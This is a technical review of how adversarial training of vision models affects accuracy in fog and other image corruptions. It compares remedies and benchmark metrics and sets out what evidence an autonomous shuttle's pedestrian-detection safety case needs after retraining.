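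Adversarial images can produce different statistics from clean ones, and a normalisation layer trained on both stores a mix of the two. AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, avoids this by using one set of normalisation layers for clean training images and another for adversarial images. The network processes both kinds of image with the same remaining weights. After training, the model uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

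Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | ℓ2 adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 88.2 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 83.4 | 82.9 |

AdvProp keeps nearly all of the standard model's accuracy in fog and most of adversarial training's gain on noise, but it recovers less than half of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on contrast. Kireev and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training is simpler and performs about as well. The two methods do perform about equally on average, but AdvProp is almost 11 points more accurate in fog. AdvProp was slightly more accurate at the mildest severity (91.5% against 91.1%) and less accurate at the highest (69.5% against 71.8%), so it may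 suit a vehicle that stops in bad weather.

AdvProp may not protect the deployed model against attacks, because that model uses the clean normalisation layers and training never exposed it to attacks with those layers in place. It may have gained some resistance through the shared weights, but Kireev and colleagues don't report how much, and they chose the perturbation budget for accuracy on corruptions. The engineers would have to attack the deployed version themselves before treating AdvProp as a defence.

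### Searching for harmful but realistic changes

AdversarialAugment, the method of Calian and colleagues, keeps the worst-case search of adversarial training but changes what the attacker controls. It starts from an image-to-image network, for instance one trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures. Small changes to that network's weights make it produce corrupted copies, with shifted colours or altered textures. The method searches for the weight changes that do the most harm to the classifier:

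min over θ of the average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ν of L(f_θ(c_{φ+δ}(x)), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier, c is the image-to-image network, φ is the network's original weights and δ is the change to them. The norm is the largest ratio, across layers, of the size of the change to the size of the layer's original weights. The limit ν is 0.015, so no layer's weights may change by more than 1.5%. On CIFAR-10 the search takes ten steps. If the result differs too much from the original picture, the method blends the two until the difference is acceptable.

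The full search for weight changes gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, while random changes of the same permitted size gave 71.7%, about the same as standard training. The full search also raised accuracy at low contrast from 71.8% to 85.1%.

Calian and colleagues used the same network and code to train every model below, including the two that had ordinary adversarial training at the usual budgets. DeepAugment also distorts pictures by altering the weights of image-to-image networks, but it chooses the alterations by hand-written random rules instead of a search. The last two columns give accuracy under strong attacks.

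| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2 | 83.0 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| AugMix + DeepAugment | 95.4 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
| AdversarialAugment | 93.4 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 9.3 | 41.1 |
| AdversarialAugment + DeepAugment | 91.2 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 26.3 | 56.3 |
| All three | 94.9 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
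| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.1 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 76.4 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 91.0 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 82.6 | 67.1 | 79.8 |

This is the most useful comparison of remedies for the shuttle company, and no method in it does well on every test. The combination of all three methods is excellent in fog and at low contrast, but it resists the ℓ2 attack on fewer than one picture in five. A model trained with ℓ2 adversarial training resists the attack on two thirds of pictures, but it misclassifies a third of foggy pictures even without an attack.

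The table also helps to separate the loss in fog from a general loss of accuracy. The standard model and the ℓ2-trained model have almost the same clean accuracy, but the ℓ2-trained model is 17 points less accurate in fog and 16 points less accurate at low contrast. The standard model is weak for CIFAR-10, which if anything makes the gap more striking.

Adding AdversarialAugment to AugMix and DeepAugment raises average accuracy only from 92.0% to 92.2% and lowers accuracy in fog by 1.5 points. It makes the model more resistant to adversarial attacks, but that resistance falls quickly as the attacks get stronger. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, the combined model classified 13.9% of images correctly.

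Calian and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where they trained on smaller crops to save computation, but resistance to attack was much weaker. Their best model for corruptions used four image-to-image networks with AugMix and DeepAugment. It raised accuracy in fog from 53.9% to 59.0% and at low contrast from 36.7% to 60.4%, but AugMix and DeepAugment without the search reached 62.5% in fog. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, the best model for corruptions classified 3.9% of images correctly. Another version reached 12.8% under the same attack and about 57% in fog.

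### Learning what bad weather looks like

AdversarialAugment produces plausible changes that don't match any particular kind of weather. A company that knows which conditions it will face could try to train on those. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) does this with a learned model of natural variation, G(x, δ), which turns a clear picture x into one with snow or haze. The setting δ controls details such as how heavy the snow is.

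To build G, they collect clear pictures and snowy ones. The pictures need no labels, and no scene has to appear in both collections. An image-translation network learns to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which someone took it, so that it can keep the first and vary the second. The classifier then learns from both the clear picture and its translated copies. Robey and colleagues choose the copies in three ways:

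- Model-based robust training tries several random settings and keeps those with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, as projected gradient descent does with pixels.
- Model-based data augmentation uses several random settings and trains on all the copies.

One experiment resembles the shuttle's situation because examples of mild bad weather are easier to collect than examples of severe weather. The researchers used traffic-sign pictures with haze levels from 0 to 5 and built G from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2. The comparison models had labelled pictures at both levels, which should have given them an advantage.

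| Accuracy in haze (%) at level | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 83.8 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Model-based robust training | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.1 |

Model-based training does far better than the other methods at the heavier levels. Adversarial training on pixels usually does worse in fog than ordinary training, but in the second row it does better at every level, perhaps because its training data included mild haze. In a separate test without labelled haze, adversarial training scored 50.9% against 57.2% for ordinary training. One dataset is weak evidence, and ordinary training did oddly badly at level 3 even though its training data included level 2. The shuttle's engineers could easily test this explanation by including their recordings of light fog in the adversarial training.

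A learned model of weather can also carry over to new data. Robey and colleagues learned a change in brightness from one set of traffic signs and used it to train a classifier on another set, which raised accuracy under the new lighting from 47.6% to 73.0%. They also chained two models to imitate two conditions at once. This raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with both fog and altered contrast from 8.4% to 23.2%.

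On ImageNet-C, model-based data augmentation raised accuracy from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog and from 41.1% to 50.0% on contrast. The method chooses its settings at random, so these gains don't depend on an adversarial search. AugMix did better in fog, at 29.1%. Robey and colleagues report 0.72% for AugMix on contrast, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Calian and colleagues found large gains on contrast with AugMix, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

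None of this training asks the classifier to resist changes to individual pixels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, treats pixel attacks in one part and changes of conditions in another. In principle, one could join the two by minimising

max over δ and η of L(f(G(x, δ) + η), y)

where η is a pixel change within the usual budget. This would train the model to withstand an attacker who alters the camera feed in fog. It would also expose the model to the conflict over faint edges that may cause the losses in the first place, so there is no reason to assume that it would work as well as either method alone.

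### Two networks with different strengths

If resistance to noise and accuracy in fog pull a single network in different directions, a system could use two. Saikia and colleagues train one expert for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, then average their predictions. Both experts start from varied augmentation such as AugMix. The first also trains on noise and blur, with the smoothing penalty on its first layer's output:

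Σ |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|

where x_{i,j} is the output at row i and column j. The second trains on pictures with altered contrast.

In a single network trained on ImageNet-100, adding the penalty to AugMix lowered average error on corrupted pictures from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised error on clean ones from 11.8% to 14.8%. Saikia and colleagues report that the pair of networks improves accuracy on corrupted pictures, including driving pictures taken in real bad weather, without losing accuracy on clean ones. The pair also beats two ordinary networks averaged together, so the gain is more than the usual benefit of combining two networks. Both networks have to run on every frame.

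Neither expert is designed to resist attacks. If the company paired an adversarially trained network with a standard one, simply averaging their outputs could undo the protection. Suppose an attacked picture contains a pedestrian. The adversarially trained network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7, and the standard network, which the attack has fooled, gives it 0.05. The average is below 0.4, so the system misses the pedestrian. Switching to the standard network only in fog would preserve the protection on clear days but leave the system vulnerable to attacks in fog.

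### Adjusting normalisation in use

The normalisation layers described above store μ and σ from the training data. Fog changes the mean and spread of the numbers inside the network, so the stored values no longer fit. Test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ from a batch of the pictures the system is currently receiving, and it can leave the learned weights unchanged. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues and by Nandy and colleagues showing that this improves robustness to corruptions. Nandy and colleagues apply it to adversarially trained models.

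Low contrast is close to an ideal case for the method. If w is a filter in the first layer and s is the sum of its weights, its response to a picture with contrast c and average brightness m is

w · (m + c(X − m)) = c (w · X) + (1 − c) m s

When c and m are the same for every picture in the batch, lowering the contrast multiplies all the responses by c and adds a constant. Recomputing μ removes the constant and recomputing σ removes the factor, so later layers receive the same inputs as at full contrast. In practice the cancellation is not exact, because m varies from picture to picture and real fog is thicker over distant parts of a scene.

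Recomputing σ also scales up any perturbation an attacker has added to the faded picture. Adaptation may therefore recover much of the accuracy, but like any other way of restoring contrast, it can't recover the original resistance to attack.

Adjusting batch normalisation also poses practical problems for a vehicle. Successive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so their statistics reflect the street as well as the weather. An attacker who controls some frames can also influence how the network processes the others. Many vision transformers have no batch normalisation layers to adjust.

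### More data and larger pretrained models

Collecting more data is the least specialised remedy. Kireev and colleagues note that pretraining on a very large set of captioned images, as with CLIP, can substantially improve robustness to corruptions and other shifts. Such a set probably includes many images of foggy scenes. The company would still need to find out how much of that advantage remains after adversarial training.

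Recent tests on large pretrained models are discouraging. In captioning tests by Malik and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning removed most of CLIP's stability in fog. It also lowered average accuracy on corrupted images in all three versions of the transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang trained.

An older result is more encouraging about average accuracy. Calian and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained with extra data and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It reached 87.7% on corrupted images, 5 points above Calian and colleagues' own ℓ2-trained model and level with AugMix. The model could still lose a lot of accuracy in fog, because fog is only one of the 15 corruptions in the average.

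## From benchmark scores to operating conditions

If the shuttle company chooses between a standard model and an adversarially trained one by comparing their corruption accuracy, it could pick the wrong model even if every benchmark figure is correct. The average gives each corruption the same weight, but the shuttle operates in some conditions every week and never in others. Simulated fog may also affect a model differently from real fog.

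### When average accuracy and mCE disagree

Yin and colleagues write mean corruption error (mCE) as

mCE = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖₛ(f₀) ]

where Eₖₛ(f) is the error rate of model f under corruption k at severity s, K is the number of corruptions and f₀ is the baseline model. With the standard model as the baseline, the standard model scores exactly 1 and anything higher is worse.

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened mCE from 1.00 to 1.08. Four of the 15 corruptions are enough to show how average accuracy can improve while mCE gets worse.

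| Corruption | Standard error (%) | Adversarially trained error (%) | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 43.2 | 19.8 | −23.4 | 0.46 |
| Pixelation | 26.8 | 14.7 | −12.1 | 0.55 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | +7.9 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 27.4 | +17.3 | 2.73 |

The standard model made few errors in fog, so an increase of 17 points multiplied its error rate by 2.7. The error rate on glass blur fell by more points, but it started high, so its ratio fell only to 0.46. A ratio can't go below zero and has no upper limit, so one large increase in a low error rate can cancel several improvements. The mCE of the other 14 corruptions without fog would be 0.96, an improvement on the standard model.

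The choice of baseline also affects which model scores better. If the adversarially trained model is the baseline, the standard model's mCE is 1.20, so each model looks worse when measured against the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid this contradiction by using a third network, AlexNet, as the baseline for every comparison. They add that any baseline will do, even one that gets every picture wrong. But with that baseline, mCE is the average error, and the adversarially trained model scores better.

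They also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before taking the ratios, and so measures how much corruption increases a model's error. The adversarially trained model's relative mCE is 0.44, with the standard model again as the baseline. Depending on the formula, the same measurements make the adversarially trained model look somewhat better, slightly worse or more than twice as stable. An engineer reading a single score needs to know which formula and baseline produced it.

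### Weighting errors by exposure

None of these scores takes account of how often a vehicle meets each condition. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy over corruptions drawn with roughly their real-world frequency. The benchmark uses equal weights instead, and leaves clear pictures out of the average. A company can put both back by calculating

total error = Σₖ wₖ Eₖ

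where wₖ is the share of images that the camera records in condition k, and clear weather counts as one of the conditions.

The example below uses two CIFAR-10 models from Kireev and colleagues, a standard one and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which gave the best average. The shares are invented.

| Condition | Share of images | Standard error (%) | Adversarially trained error (%) | Contribution to total, standard | Contribution to total, adversarially trained |
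|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Fog | 8% | 11.5 | 22.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 2% | 52.9 | 16.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 100% | | | 6.4 | 7.9 |

Total error rises from 6.4% to 7.9%, although the benchmark average improves by 8.8 points. Clear images contribute more of the increase than fog does, because they make up nine in ten images, so even a small loss of accuracy on them adds many errors. The large gain on noisy images lowers total error by only 0.7 points. With fog still at 8%, about 6% of images would have to be noisy before the adversarially trained model made fewer errors overall. A shuttle that often runs after dark might record a higher share of noisy images than that.

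The corruption figures are averages over five severity levels, so they are probably too pessimistic for a vehicle that stops in heavy fog. They also come from 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often a real shuttle would miss a pedestrian. The example shows only that a benchmark average and an exposure-weighted total can move in opposite directions.

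Real shares would have to come from conditions on the route. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying operational design domains, distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for (its design domain) from the real conditions where it will run (its target operational domain). Weather records for the district describe the target domain. Heavy fog will occur there, but it drops out of the sum if the shuttle does not drive in it. This works only if the shuttle detects heavy fog in time, so ISO requires that the system or its dispatcher be able to compare current conditions with the design domain.

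Here the error rate in fog almost doubles but adds less than one point to the exposure-weighted total. Those errors would also cluster on a few foggy mornings, when every pedestrian on the route faces the higher risk. The company would therefore need the error rate for each condition as well as the total.

### Which operating conditions have a benchmark corruption

The next difficulty is finding a benchmark figure for each condition. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification that fed into the ISO standard, gives units and bands for weather, airborne particles and light. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew it in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), which helps companies apply the ISO standard. The older bands are still convenient for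 comparison with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Operating condition | How the 2020 specification describes it | Closest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mist and fog | Visibility in metres | Fog |
| Snowfall | Light if visibility exceeds 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | Snow |
| Rainfall | Light below 2.5 mm an hour, heavy from 7.6 to 50 | None |
| Wind | Average speed and gusts in metres per second | None |
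| Sand, dust, smoke, volcanic ash, marine particles | Type of particle | None, though fog may resemble some |
| Daylight | Above 2,000 lux, with the sun's height and direction | Brightness and contrast, in part |
| Night and low light | Night is below 1 lux | Noise, in part |
| Cloud cover | Eighths of the sky | Contrast, loosely |
| Street lamps and oncoming headlights | Presence | None |
| Wet, icy, flooded or snow-covered road | Type of surface condition | None |

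Rain is the most obvious omission from ImageNet-C. The benchmark also lacks glare from a low sun, headlights at night and reflections from a wet road, all of which a shuttle could encounter on one winter evening. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, whereas ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time.

Conversely, many of the benchmark's corruptions are unrelated to weather. Pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion concern the camera, the file or the geometry of the picture. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training raised average accuracy across all the corruptions by 3.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on each of the four that directly imitate weather or daylight (snow, fog, brightness and contrast), and their average fell from 88% to 80%. The gains were on noise, which does matter at night, and on pixelation,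 compression and some kinds of blur. A company that took the overall rise to mean better accuracy in bad weather would therefore be wrong.

"Light fog" also needs a number before anyone can test it. Under the ISO standard, a developer who lists a broad attribute without limits takes on everything beneath it. A system that can handle only light rain must therefore say so, with a figure such as 2.5 mm an hour. For fog, Khastgir uses the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light, the share that survives a distance d is

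0.05^(d/V)

where V is the optical range. When V is 200 metres, 47% of the light survives 50 metres and 22% survives 100 metres.

The contrast between a pedestrian and a wall just behind them shrinks by roughly the same factor. An edge of 60 brightness levels in clear air would shrink to about 28 levels at 50 metres and 13 at 100 metres, ignoring any processing in the camera. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8 levels can erase an edge of up to 16 levels. If adversarial training teaches models to ignore edges that an attacker could erase, the retrained model might find the nearer pedestrian and miss the farther one in the same fog. ImageNet-C can't test this, because its fog program adds a cloud-like texture to a photograph with no information about distance.

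### Severity levels

The five severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions or programs. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point out that level 3 of one corruption can change an image much more than level 3 of another, even within one benchmark. Two programs that both call their effect "Gaussian blur" also use different scales, one designed to stress a model and the other to produce steps that people can see.

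Becker and colleagues' remedy is to leave the corruption programs unchanged and measure what each one does. For every corruption and level, they average the distance between the clean and degraded versions of each picture, using three measures, including the perceptual distance LPIPS. The steps between levels are uneven, and for some corruptions a higher level doesn't always give a larger distance. They stress that these distances describe the picture and don't predict how hard it is for a model.

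A network that does well at one level of corruption may not do well even at the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using either ordinary training or one of more than 20 methods meant to help models generalise to new conditions. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks, averaged over the three that did best at level 4 for each method. Spectral decoupling is one of the generalisation methods.

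| Accuracy (%) at noise level | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

Testing only up to level 4 would show no difference between the methods. At level 6 they are 22 points apart, although results for ordinary training vary a lot at that level. Among small networks, the models that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise.

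Testing only the hardest condition is unreliable too, because it can miss poor performance in milder ones. Li, Hong and colleagues also darkened CIFAR-10 pictures and added the noise that cameras produce in low light. Networks trained on both clean pictures and the darkest ones did worse on mildly darkened pictures, and even on clean ones, than networks trained only on clean pictures.

These experiments did not involve adversarial attacks, but in Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained model also fell further behind the standard one as the simulated fog got thicker. Test drives at 400 metres' visibility would be poor evidence of how a model performs at 200 metres, and the adversarially trained model might need tests at more closely spaced visibility levels than the standard one did.

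### Simulated and real weather compared

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how realistic the standard corruptions are using semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They scored each network on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

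The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the true labels assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages these ratios over all classes. The correlations below show how well a network's score on simulated pictures predicts its score on real ones.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
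|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That is reasonable for ranking networks roughly but too generous for a safety engineer, because a correlation of 0.35 means that simulated fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. A high correlation also doesn't mean the scores are equal, since a network could lose twice as much accuracy in real snow as in simulated snow while the ranking stayed the same.

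The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness program only makes pictures brighter. The result for fog matters more here because most of the measured harm from adversarial training occurs in fog, and nearly all of those measurements used simulated fog.

Simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 11 points in simulated fog but raised it by 6 under simulated frost. If real fog affects models more like simulated frost does, adversarial training could lower accuracy in real fog much less than the benchmark suggests, or even raise it.

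One correlation between segmentation networks at one severity is weak evidence for that conclusion. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, models responded very similarly to lens flare and to simulated haze that thickens with distance (a correlation of 0.94). The paper still treats the two separately because similar scores can have different causes. Adversarial training might affect one cause and not the other.

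Other comparisons are more favourable to simulation. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. It reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, pretraining and varied augmentation, also helped on the real blur. Blur may be an easy case, though, because a program can reproduce much of its effect without information about what is in the scene.

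*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tested three versions of a detector on real road pictures from the BDD100K collection. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on pictures with altered textures and one on both. The combined training was meant to improve robustness to simulated corruptions, and it also improved results in rain, in snow and at night. But the weather labels were a weak test. Weather had little effect on any of the detectors, much less than night did, and pictures labelled "rainy" often showed only wet roads. A company that relies on a public collection of "fog" or "rain" pictures should therefore look at the pictures before trusting the score.

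Developers have tried to make simulated weather more realistic, but each way of checking its realism is incomplete. CrowdCC adjusts its simulated rain and snow until certain image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real weather photographs. According to the paper, this checks appearance and doesn't show that the models that do best in simulated weather would also do best in real weather.

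*A-BDD* (2024), a set of road pictures with simulated rain, fog and sun glare, uses a weather classifier to check the simulations. For each condition, the classifier assigned over 52% of the pictures from at least one version of the simulation to the intended weather. But it labelled 46% of the pictures with the lightest simulated rain as fog and only about 10% as rain. By a statistical measure of distance between sets of pictures, however, these were closer to real rain than to real fog. Neither check measures how many pedestrians a detector misses.

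A more direct check is to train on simulated conditions and test on real ones. *Vision in adverse weather* (2022) did this for autonomous racing cars, using a network that turns sunny pictures into night-time ones. Training on the generated pictures improved five detectors on real night pictures by 32 points on average. Training with generated water droplets on the lens worked less well. It made two of the detectors slightly worse on real droplets, though it improved the same two at night. Simulated pictures can therefore help a model in real conditions without copying those conditions faithfully, so they are more useful for training than for showing that the training worked.

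### Why ImageNet-C may no longer test web-trained models

A web-trained model may score high on ImageNet-C only because it saw similar images during training. *LAION-C* gives three kinds of evidence that this often happens.

- Searching LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related ideas easily turns up pictures that look like ImageNet-C.
- Modern models reach similar, high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differ widely on LAION-C's own distortions.
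- The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of pictures, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

The second point is the weakest, since a test can be harder without being less familiar. The researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the new distortions to check that the pictures still contained the information needed to recognise them. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on one distortion and from 25% to 67% on another, so the pictures had kept much of that information.

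The six distortions are deliberately artificial. They include rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers and cutting it into bent vertical lines. None of them simulates weather, and the closest to a driving condition is a checkerboard of light and dark squares, which tests whether a model can adjust to local changes in lighting.

LAION-C is therefore a better test of how a model handles unexpected conditions, but it can't replace ImageNet-C as evidence about fog. When the operating condition is stated, earlier exposure to it is useful, and the shuttle company would be glad if its model had already seen a million foggy streets. The company needs to know whether the benefit of that exposure remains after adversarial training. Captioning tests by Malik and colleagues suggest that a short adversarial fine-tuning can remove much of it.

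Exposure also protects less than one might expect when the task changes. Li, Hong and colleagues trained a simple final layer on top of CLIP to read handwritten digits, and it did nearly as well on clean digits as a network trained from scratch. With the mildest noise added, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored more than 40 points below that network. They suspect that such noise is rare in CLIP's training images.

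### Detectors and segmentation networks

A shuttle has to locate pedestrians as well as recognise them, so it uses a detector or a segmentation network. The fog results from Ford, Yin, Rusak, Kireev and their colleagues all come from classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The comparisons with real weather above include detection and segmentation, but they cover ordinary networks, altered textures and generated weather. None of these studies shows how adversarial training affects a detector in real fog, in real rain or at night.

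*Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) is more relevant to the question. It proposes adversarial contrastive learning to make detectors more resistant to common corruptions. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal features to different versions of the same picture. The paper reviews adversarial training of detectors as a defence against attacks separately from research on driving in bad weather, but the shuttle company needs an answer that combines the two.

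Results for classifiers could overstate or understate the effect of adversarial training on a detector. A detector's loss has one part for what an object is and another for where it is. The training attack can target either part, and the choice may change what the network learns to ignore. A detector can also use the road and the rest of the scene to find a faint figure, which might reduce the drop in accuracy in fog. But a distant pedestrian fills only a few pixels and has some of the faintest edges in the picture, so the drop could also be larger.

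Detection and segmentation scores also have the problem of averaging. Mean intersection over union weights the classes "person" and "sky" equally, and it counts pixels, so a distant pedestrian hardly affects it. A retrained network could keep its overall score in fog by labelling roads and buildings well while missing more people.

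## What a safety claim can rest on after adversarial training

The shuttle company claims in its safety case that, in fog with visibility of at least 200 metres, the pedestrian detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 within braking distance. The evidence dates from before the retraining, and only some of it applies to the new model.

### Which evidence survives the retraining

Most of the hazard analysis still applies, because the shuttle can injure someone by failing to brake whichever weights its detector uses. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles, leaves hazard analysis to the safety engineering of the whole vehicle. But a retrained model can fail in new ways. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires engineers to analyze the safety of the model's outputs in detail and report any new kind of failure to the vehicle-level assessment. After adversarial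 training, they should check particularly whether the detector misses pedestrians who appear faint or are in unusual places.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep and review | The hazards belong to the vehicle, but the model may have new ways of causing them |
| Miss-rate limit | Keep | It follows from the acceptable risk |
| Brake tests | Keep | They don't involve the model |
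| Labelled fog recordings | Keep if still representative | The camera and route are the same |
| Miss rate in each condition | Measure again | It describes the old weights |
| Calibration | Measure again | The new model's confidence may mean something different |
| Thresholds in monitors | Set again | The engineers chose them to suit the old model |
| Rule for combining video frames | Check again | The new model's misses may last longer |
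| Match between simulated and real fog | Check again | The new model may react to differences that the old one ignored |

Monitor thresholds are easy to overlook because they sit outside the model. Suppose the shuttle slows down whenever the detector's confidence drops below 0.6, because the old model was nearly always right above that level in fog. If the new model is often wrong at 0.7, the shuttle will keep its speed when it should slow down. A separate visibility sensor avoids this problem because its readings don't depend on the detector. But the company based its 200-metre limit on the old model's results, so it has to justify that number again.

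The rule for combining frames has a similar weakness. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that acts on the majority result from several frames, using a pedestrian detector that is right on 80% of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If the detector instead misses a faint pedestrian in all five frames or in none, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Retraining could therefore make the vehicle less safe without changing single-frame accuracy, if it made errors more correlated across frames.

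The company can test the new model on the old fog recordings instead of waiting for another winter, but replaying them can make the model look better than it is. When the old model detected a pedestrian, the shuttle braked, so the later frames show a slower approach than if the new model had been driving. If the new model detects a pedestrian only after that braking began, the result should count as undecided until the engineers have recreated the scene on a track or in a simulator. If the shuttle saved video only when the old model reported a pedestrian, the recordings also can't be used to find some misses.

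### Three inferences that fail

Showing that the new model resists attack does not show that it is robust in the sense the safety claim requires. Hawkins and colleagues require every set of safety requirements for a machine-learning model to cover robustness, by which they mean performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as flooded roads or the output of a failing sensor. Their guidance can be confusing because it also lists robustness to perturbations around single test points as a possible measure. They later warn that a proof of resistance to pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how well a network performs in rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.06 is about 15 brightness levels, nearly twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

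The EU's AI Act separates the two meanings of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match the Act's robustness requirement to non-adversarial robustness and its cybersecurity requirement to adversarial robustness. They also found that one of the Act's recitals still uses "technical robustness" for resistance to attack, apparently a leftover from earlier policy documents. An engineer who sees "robustness" in a report should check how the testers altered the images, because the word can have either meaning.

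A rise in average corruption score doesn't show that the model covers the operating domain, because the average is weak evidence about any one condition. Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 averaged 83.4% over 15 corruptions. A model that got every foggy picture wrong could reach the same average by scoring 89.4% on the other 14. The average also provides no direct evidence about rain, which the benchmark doesn't include.

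Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They ask for evidence on each relevant way the inputs can vary, and on combinations of these variations. In their example of a road-sign classifier, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but they require the developer to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

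Earlier weather tests do not necessarily hold after adversarial training, even if accuracy on clear images barely changed. Clean accuracy predicts how standard models perform on some new photographs, but not how adversarially trained models perform in fog. Calian and colleagues' standard and ℓ2-trained models differed by 17 points in fog despite being almost equally accurate on clean images.

Two models with equal accuracy can also make different errors. If each misses ten of 1,000 pedestrians on clear days, they may miss entirely different people. The new model's ten might all be people in grey coats against grey walls, whose outlines would disappear first in fog. Comparing the lists of misses could reveal this before anyone drives in fog, though it wouldn't replace the fog test.

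### One sub-claim for each condition

The original claim treats all fog with visibility above 200 metres as one condition, day or night. A better version includes, for each condition, a miss-rate limit, a comparison with the earlier model, and the best available reason to doubt the result. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Limit on misses | Largest rise allowed over the earlier model | Counter-argument to answer |
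|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 0.05 points | Most test pedestrians were on pavements or crossings, so the model may be using the background |
| Daylight fog, visibility 500–1,000 m | 1% | 0.2 points | The visibility figures came from a weather station several kilometres away |
| Daylight fog, visibility 200–500 m | 1% | 0.2 points | Few recordings come from below 250 m |
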